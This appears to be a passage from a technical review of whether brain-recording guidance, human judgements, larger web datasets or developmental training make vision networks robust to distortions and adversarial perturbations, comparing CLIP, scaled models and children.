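In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network to classify small greyscale photographs and, from its early layers, to predict the responses of 458 V1 neurons. The recordings came from two macaques, which viewed about 24,000 photographs for 120 milliseconds each. Although the network never trained on distorted images, it was more accurate than an ordinary network on 9 of 14 standard corruptions. It did better on noise, blur and digital damage, but not on weather effects.

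Safarani and colleagues tested whether a second task helps just by making training harder. They trained another network on the same neural responses, paired with the wrong images, and it gained no robustness.

They also tested the method's assumption that a network can become robust to distorted images by imitating a robust network's responses to clean ones. They first made a network's early layers robust by training on the test distortions. They then trained a new network to imitate those layers' responses to clean images. In most cases, the new network became almost as robust as the first, without training on any distorted images.

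*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from macaque IT to guide a network's later layers. The network became more similar to IT, even for monkeys and images left out of training. It also became more robust to adversarial attacks and agreed better with human behaviour on several benchmarks.

Recordings from more brain areas do not always help more. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) guided one network with recordings from V1, IT and V4, which lies between V1 and IT. It tested three measures of how well the network matched the brain. Training with the best measure significantly improved accuracy on 4 of 19 corruptions, training with another improved it on 2, and training with the third improved it on none. The network was shallow and reached only about 45% accuracy on clean images from 100 classes.

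Their control experiments also gave mixed results. Randomising the recordings made no difference to the method that had improved robustness to two corruptions, so its gains can't have come from what the neurons encode. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which shuffled or artificial V1 data improved a network about as much as real data. The networks, datasets and losses all differ from those of Safarani and colleagues, so these results don't directly contradict theirs, but they do make a gain from neural guidance hard to interpret without a shuffled control.

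### Seven areas of the human brain

In *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared areas along the human visual system. They trained seven ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes, guiding each network with data from a different area. The main data came from one person who had viewed 9,841 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen.

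All seven guided networks were more robust to attack than the unguided one. V1 and V2, the next area along, gave similar gains, and V4 gave a larger one. Three later areas gave still larger gains, and the temporal-occipital area (TO) gave the largest. The order was similar with data from three other people, with several other attacks including AutoAttack, and when the networks' features were used to caption images instead of classifying them. The gains were smaller on the small images of CIFAR-100 but followed the same pattern.

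The experiment had three further controls. One network imitated a predictor with random weights, to test whether any second target would help. The other two imitated real V1 or TO predictions, but for a different image from the one they were classifying. None of the three showed the gains of the guided networks, so the benefit seems to depend on information about the particular image.

Shao, Ma and colleagues also compared neural guidance with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. Weight decay can make a network's output change more smoothly as the image changes, which should make attacks harder. But networks trained with weight decay had a lower shape bias than comparably smooth networks guided by later areas. Perturbations computed against an ordinary network also fooled the weight-decay networks more often than the guided ones.

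The ranking of areas is less certain than the overall benefit. TO had the cleanest signal and the most accurate predictor, so its lead may partly reflect better data. It is also a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study for object recognition. fMRI is too slow to separate an area's first response from later feedback, so the V1 data may contain information sent back from higher visual areas.

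### The gains beside those of adversarial training

Shao, Ma and colleagues report accuracy under attack as a share of each network's clean accuracy. This makes networks easier to compare but can hide a loss of accuracy. A network that falls from 80% to 20% under attack scores 25% on this measure, while one that falls from 60% to 18% scores 30%, even though the second network classifies fewer attacked images correctly.

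Li and colleagues found that guidance from mouse V1 raised the average size of the smallest successful perturbation from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255, while guidance from monkey V1 raised it by only about a third. Both guided networks were slightly less accurate on clean images and more accurate on corrupted ones, especially those with high-frequency noise.

Training with mouse recordings more than doubled the perturbation needed to fool the network. This is a substantial gain, but the network is still far less robust than adversarially trained ones. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's catalogue classifies about 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255. For the mouse-guided network, the smallest successful perturbation varied between images with a standard deviation of 1.61/255. An attack of 8/255 is about three standard deviations above the average, so the network would classify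 few images correctly. The comparison is approximate because the mouse-guided network used greyscale images. Guo and colleagues suggest that single IT neurons are no more robust than adversarially trained units. If so, better recordings may not close the gap.

### Similarity judgements and attention maps

Human judgements are easier to collect than brain recordings, and they reflect the work of the whole visual system. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures, such as a dog, a cat and a truck, and picks the one that fits least well. The choice identifies the other two as the most similar pair. A network can make the same kind of choice by converting its similarity scores into probabilities:

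p(1 and 2 are the pair) = exp(s₁₂) / (exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃) + exp(s₂₃))

Here s₁₂ is the network's similarity score for pictures 1 and 2. If the scores for the three pairs are 2, 1 and 0, the first pair gets a probability of about 67%. Training raises the probability of the pair that people chose.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to human similarity judgements, used it to generate judgements for many more images, and trained other networks on those. These networks agreed better with human similarity judgements and were more accurate under distribution shift. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) cite other work that links agreement with people to accuracy under distribution shift. Neither result covers perturbations computed to fool the network.

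Another approach trains networks to rely on the same image regions that people use to recognise an object. One map shows the regions people rely on, and another shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for the correct class. Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, added a loss that penalises differences between the two maps. This made the maps more alike without reducing the networks' accuracy on ordinary images.

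This improves agreement with people, but in a different sense from error consistency. A network can rely on a dog's face, as people do, and still respond to a faint pattern there that people ignore. An attacker could then change the network's answer by altering only the face. Matching the maps therefore gives little reason to expect adversarial robustness.

### Whether human-like networks are more robust in general

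Guidance experiments modify networks, whereas Hoak and colleagues looked for a correlation between Brain-Score results and adversarial robustness across 118 existing models. They scored the models on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks and attacked them with AutoAttack. They kept the attack budgets small, from a quarter of a brightness level to one level, so that most models' accuracy would not fall to zero. They left out seven networks with the V1 input stage because AutoAttack would not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients.

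Models' average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in their robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget. At the two larger budgets, that relationship was not significant, and scores on many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

A few benchmarks were much better predictors, including V1 and V2 responses to texture images and the tendency to choose shape on cue-conflict images. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, some strong correlations could arise by chance, although the best predictors had a common theme. Adversarial training could also explain the link with shape, because it raises both robustness and this shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant link between the two in networks without adversarial training.

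Conversely, making a network robust seems to make it more like the brain, at least for V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* reports that adversarially trained networks predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons better than ordinary networks, in both architectures tested. Their preferred spatial frequencies were also closer to those of V1. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, adversarial robustness was the only measure that predicted how well a network matched neural responses to naturalistic images. Standard tests of out-of-distribution accuracy were not reliable predictors.

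Results differ for the later visual areas. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. Adversarial training had made the networks much less like ordinary ones, but also less like the brain. That fits the finding by Reznik and colleagues that robust networks often disagree with people about what an image shows.

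Making a network more like IT has made it more robust, but adversarial training can make networks far more robust without making them more like IT. The V1 result used a different measure of similarity, which may explain some of the contrast between early and late visual areas.

### What the recordings pass on

Training a network on brain recordings can make it more robust without revealing why. To investigate, Safarani and colleagues reconstructed images from a network's responses while limiting each reconstruction's total contrast, so that the contrast was concentrated in the features the network responds to most. Reconstructions from the network guided by monkey recordings emphasised edges and the regions most likely to attract a viewer's gaze, and a change in frequency preference could not fully account for this. But the evidence is correlational, and nobody has shown that a preference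 for these features causes the robustness.

Shao, Ren and colleagues, whose experiments ruled out frequency preference as the main cause, suggest looking at how a network arranges images relative to one another. Networks guided by human recordings group images from the same class more tightly, and the groups are easier to separate. In earlier experiments they cite, passing on only the coarse structure of this arrangement reproduced the pattern of robustness gains. If that holds up, the missing prior may concern the distances between images and classes more than any particular visual feature.

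The available recordings limit how far researchers can test this idea. The human data cover fewer than 10,000 photographs, and fMRI combines the activity of many neurons in each measurement. The monkey data are more precise but come from only a few hundred neurons or recording sites. The predictors that extend the data to other images are themselves convolutional networks, so they may miss features of brain activity that are hard for such networks to learn. A small gain in robustness could therefore mean that the brain's responses offer little protection, or that the recordings and predictors failed to capture most of what would protect the network.

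## Larger datasets and models in place of a prior

Researchers tested most of the priors described so far on networks trained on about a million images or fewer. A rival view is that these narrow training sets cause the gap. On this view, if a dataset were large enough to include cows on beaches, cows in barns and drawings of cows, the green-background rule from the earlier example would fail too often to be useful. A network with only weak preferences would then find a better rule without anyone having to copy anything from human vision.

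### Why CLIP holds up under distribution shift

CLIP is the best evidence for this view. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the original test set, while the original CLIP models lost about 6. No earlier training method had improved robustness on that test.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five differences between CLIP and ordinary classifiers that could explain CLIP's robustness: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains a network to match each image to its own caption. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy lies above the curve for ordinary ImageNet models.

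To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their texts and another to predict the usual class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts, and both were well below CLIP. Starting the first network with the text encoder of a trained CLIP model raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

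They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language, using a collection of about 15 million Flickr images. A network first learned from the images alone, then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same collection.

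Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only when it also lowered accuracy, and contrastive training on ImageNet images without text helped little or not at all. To judge whether the number of images mattered, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies, in which training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. They conclude that the kind of images used in training explains almost all of CLIP's robustness.

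This supports a narrower version of the rival view. Adding images of the same kind makes a network more accurate, but lifting it above the curve requires more varied images. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers collect varied images without labelling them by hand. However, the networks in these experiments were much less accurate than CLIP, so the conclusion involves some extrapolation. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

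### Drawings and paintings in the training images

Two standard shifted test sets are ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions. These are new kinds of image for a network trained on photographs, but not necessarily for one trained on the web, which is full of drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train CLIP models. It contained near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's own training set contained near copies of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

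That difference alone doesn't show that the copies helped, since objects that people often draw may also be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore removed training images similar to the test images and retrained CLIP. They started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet. Using another CLIP model to measure similarity, they found the ImageNet training picture closest to each test image and deleted every LAION image that was closer still. The table gives accuracy in percent.

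| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| Similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| Similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

Near copies of the test images in CLIP's training data explain only a small part of its lead on sketches. Removing them lowered its accuracy on sketches by about 5 points. CLIP still scored about 30 points higher than a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs, which would score about 14% on sketches.

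But this method doesn't remove drawing as a style from the training set. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of many other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that kept fine texture generally counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the remaining images.

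With strict settings, the classifiers identified at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images as renditions, or about 16 million. The figure for ImageNet was 0.4%. The 2023 training set, from which images similar to those in any of the six test sets had been removed, still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million images. CLIP was therefore trained on millions of drawings and paintings even in the experiment designed to control for them.

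The researchers next trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifiers had confidently identified as natural, and removed stray photographs from the rendition test sets. CLIP then did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalising to new styles. Training on one style still helped somewhat with the other.

This objection is strong for drawings and paintings, but it doesn't apply to every shift. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet consist mostly of photographs, and removing training images similar to those in either dataset changed CLIP's accuracy on that dataset by less than half a percentage point. The best networks also beat the average person on LAION-C, whose distortions are rare on the web. Even for drawings, a classifier that has seen many of them is still useful for classifying more. The objection matters most when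 a high score is used as evidence that a network generalises as people do. Even then, it is odd to compare people with a network trained only on photographs, since most children grow up with picture books.

### Larger models and the preference for shape

Some properties of human vision have appeared in larger networks without anyone building them in. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer more than five times as large as any before it. Its shape bias of 87% was the closest to the human level at the time.

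In Jaini and colleagues' comparison, however, ViT-22B had slightly lower error consistency with people than CLIP, a much smaller model. Its larger size had made it more like people in which cue it used, but not in which images it got wrong.

Using a larger language model doesn't seem to make image-reading models rely more on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images or describe them. Changing the size of the language model shifted shape bias by a few points in either direction, and the largest models did not have the highest values. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image-reading model of 2023, had one of the lowest values.

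### How children compare

If people recognise distorted images only because they have seen so much, young children should be far less robust than adults. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They turned the standard 16-class experiment into a game and showed each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. Children pointed to their answer on a sheet of icons.

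One group of children saw images with salt-and-pepper noise, another saw eidolons (images with jumbled local structure), and a third saw cue-conflict images. The experimenters told the first two groups that someone had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures or left them out in the rain.

The researchers also estimated how many images a person has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has moved their eyes to a new point about 254 million times. Counting each of these fixations as a new image gives an upper limit, because consecutive glances often look alike. Assuming a new image about every eight seconds gives a lower estimate of 10.6 million.

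In the table, the range of image counts for people runs from this lower estimate to one image per fixation. For networks, it runs from the number of different training images to the total including repeats. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the average accuracy across the moderate and strong levels of both distortions.

| Observer | Images seen (millions) | Strongest noise | Strongest eidolon | Average, distorted |
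|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4 to 6 | 11 to 254 | 30.6 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| Ages 7 to 9 | 17 to 405 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 56.1 |
| Ages 13 to 15 | 32 to 779 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 64.2 |
| Adults | 84 to 2,024 | 52.9 | 54.6 | 66.9 |
| ResNeXt | 1.3 to 115 | 7.5 | 26.3 | 28.1 |
| BiT-M | 14 to 420 | 58.8 | 17.5 | 51.3 |
| SWSL | 940 to 978 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 49.4 |
| SWAG | 3,600 to 7,200 | 76.3 | 22.5 | 65.9 |

The youngest children were much more robust than ResNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. SWAG matched the teenagers on average, but it had processed about nine times as many images as they had, even if each of their eye fixations is counted as an image. Huber and colleagues conclude that humans need much less data than networks to become robust.

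The difference looks smaller for BiT-M. Its average lies between those of the two youngest groups, and the number of images it processed is not far outside their ranges. Whether a child learns from less data than BiT-M depends on how many of the child's glances count as new images.

The results also differed greatly between the distortions, which the averages don't show. Two of the three networks with more training data than ResNeXt beat adults on the strongest noise, but all three did slightly worse than ResNeXt on the strongest eidolons. Each network classified only 80 images per condition, so small differences between networks mean little, but the gap of about 32 points between SWAG and adults is much too large to be chance. More data may have helped with noise but not eidolons because grainy photographs are common on the web and eidolons are not.

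Huber and colleagues consider human robustness essentially complete by the age of five. The young children were less accurate than adults, but much of that gap also appears on clean images, because they don't yet know some classes well. For example, they recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Under the strongest distortions, though, they also kept a smaller share of their clean-image accuracy, 43% under noise and 38% with eidolons, while adults kept 55% in both cases. Only three adults took part in each experiment, so the adult figures are less certain than the children's.

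Children also resembled adults in how they recognised objects. Children aged 4 to 6 already had a shape bias of 88%. SWAG's was 45%, below BiT-M's 57%, so training on billions of images had not produced a strong preference for shape. On noisy images, the average error consistency between people of different ages was 0.36, compared with 0.13 between people and networks.

The study does not show that children start with a better prior, because even the youngest had four years of experience with objects that move, change in the light and can be picked up. Huber and colleagues suggest that more may be learned per image from such experience than from unrelated photographs. They also suggest built-in biases, or extra learning from remembered images during sleep and imagination, as possible explanations for the children's robustness. The study can't separate these explanations.

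### Learning from one child's view

*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) examines what a network can learn from a child's experience. Orhan and Lake trained networks without labels on frames from videos recorded by cameras worn on the heads of three young children. The largest set contains 194 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Their best method trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered views of the same frame.

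They then kept the trained networks fixed and tested how useful their features were, adding at most one trainable layer. Across nine classification and segmentation tasks, the network trained on the one child's video averaged 69.7% of the performance of the same network trained on all of ImageNet. An untrained network averaged 18.6%.

Training on a random tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, also gave 69.7%. At five frames per second, 194 hours of video is about 3.5 million frames, so training on these frames worked about as well as training on a much smaller number of photographs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a child sees the same rooms and people every day. Two hundred hours of short, varied YouTube clips gave 74.5%. Both results fit Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the kind of images matters more than their number.

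Vision transformers start with no assumptions about how image positions relate to one another, yet all but the smallest did about as well as a convolutional network. The prior built into convolution therefore made little difference here. But the training method also contains a prior, because someone has to decide which alterations leave an image's content unchanged.

The 70% figure measures how useful the features are in general, so it doesn't show that a child's video makes a network robust. One result suggests that it doesn't, as networks trained on the children's videos relied more on backgrounds than the network trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet did too. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the two. Children manage this with a limited set of surroundings, perhaps because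 they also handle objects and see them move.

### Where scale has left a gap

Larger training sets have not solved the problem of adversarial perturbations. CLIP still classifies noise as a photograph of a bedroom with high confidence, and the scaling law for adversarial training predicts that matching human robustness through computing power alone would take an impractical increase. There is little reason to expect more ordinary photographs to help, because if a faint pattern predicts the label, a model will learn it at least as thoroughly from a billion photographs as from a million.

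Larger models are also poor at recognizing abstract shapes hidden in scenes. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), the paper by Lu and colleagues that introduced the developmental visual diet, tested models on 6,874 such images, with 16 shapes formed by 11 kinds of scene. The best ordinary vision transformer identified the shape in 17.13% of them, less than half the score of the much smaller ResNet-50 trained on the diet.

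The researchers also looked at how the networks grouped the images internally. An ordinary ResNet-50, a CLIP model and ResNet-50s trained on stylised images all grouped them mainly by scene, placing a village in the shape of a cat closer to other villages than to other cats. Only networks trained on the developmental diet clearly grouped them by shape. Unlike the test of chat models, this comparison doesn't depend on the wording of a question.

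The chat models in that test are too old to show whether the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness. *Mind's Eye* (2026) provides newer but less direct evidence from visual puzzles. In one, the model must find which of six abstract figures breaks a rule the others follow. The models' average accuracy was between 20% and 45%, while human experts stayed above 80% at every level of difficulty. GPT-4o's written reasoning on another task suggested that it was matching shapes by colour. These puzzles require reasoning about figures as well as seeing them, so a model could fail them and still recognise a hidden cat.

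### Testing one prior at several data sizes

Researchers could test which view is right by training the same network with and without a prior on, say, one million, ten million, 100 million and a billion images. If data can replace the prior, the prior's benefit should shrink towards zero as the training set grows, but the benefit should remain if the prior supplies something the images lack.

Suppose the loss on distorted images falls with the number of training images D as

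loss = B / D^β + E

where B, β and E are constants. This is the data part of the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to adversarial training. A prior that lowers B makes learning faster. If β is 0.3, halving B is worth about ten times as much data, but the benefit itself halves with every tenfold increase in data. A prior that lowers E improves the result by the same amount however much data there is. At a million images the two kinds of prior could look identical.

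The training sets would have to be random samples from one collection. Otherwise the larger sets might also be more varied, and variety itself affects robustness. The collection should exclude the test distortions, as the 57 million natural images largely exclude drawings. Researchers would need to measure accuracy under shift, robust accuracy and error consistency separately, because more data might replace a prior on one measure but not on another.

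The experiments on priors described earlier mostly used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or ecoset at a single size, so they can't show whether the benefits would last as datasets grow. Orhan and Lake compared architectures only on small amounts of video. Wolff and colleagues came nearest to a test when they found that blurring the test images brought both CLIP models and ordinary networks trained on far fewer images closer to people. Web-scale training had therefore not made CLIP discount fine detail as people do. But the networks also differed in architecture and training method, and the blur was applied after training, so it couldn't affect how much data a network needs. Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy, so this prior did not improve on the accuracy CLIP had already gained from the extra data.
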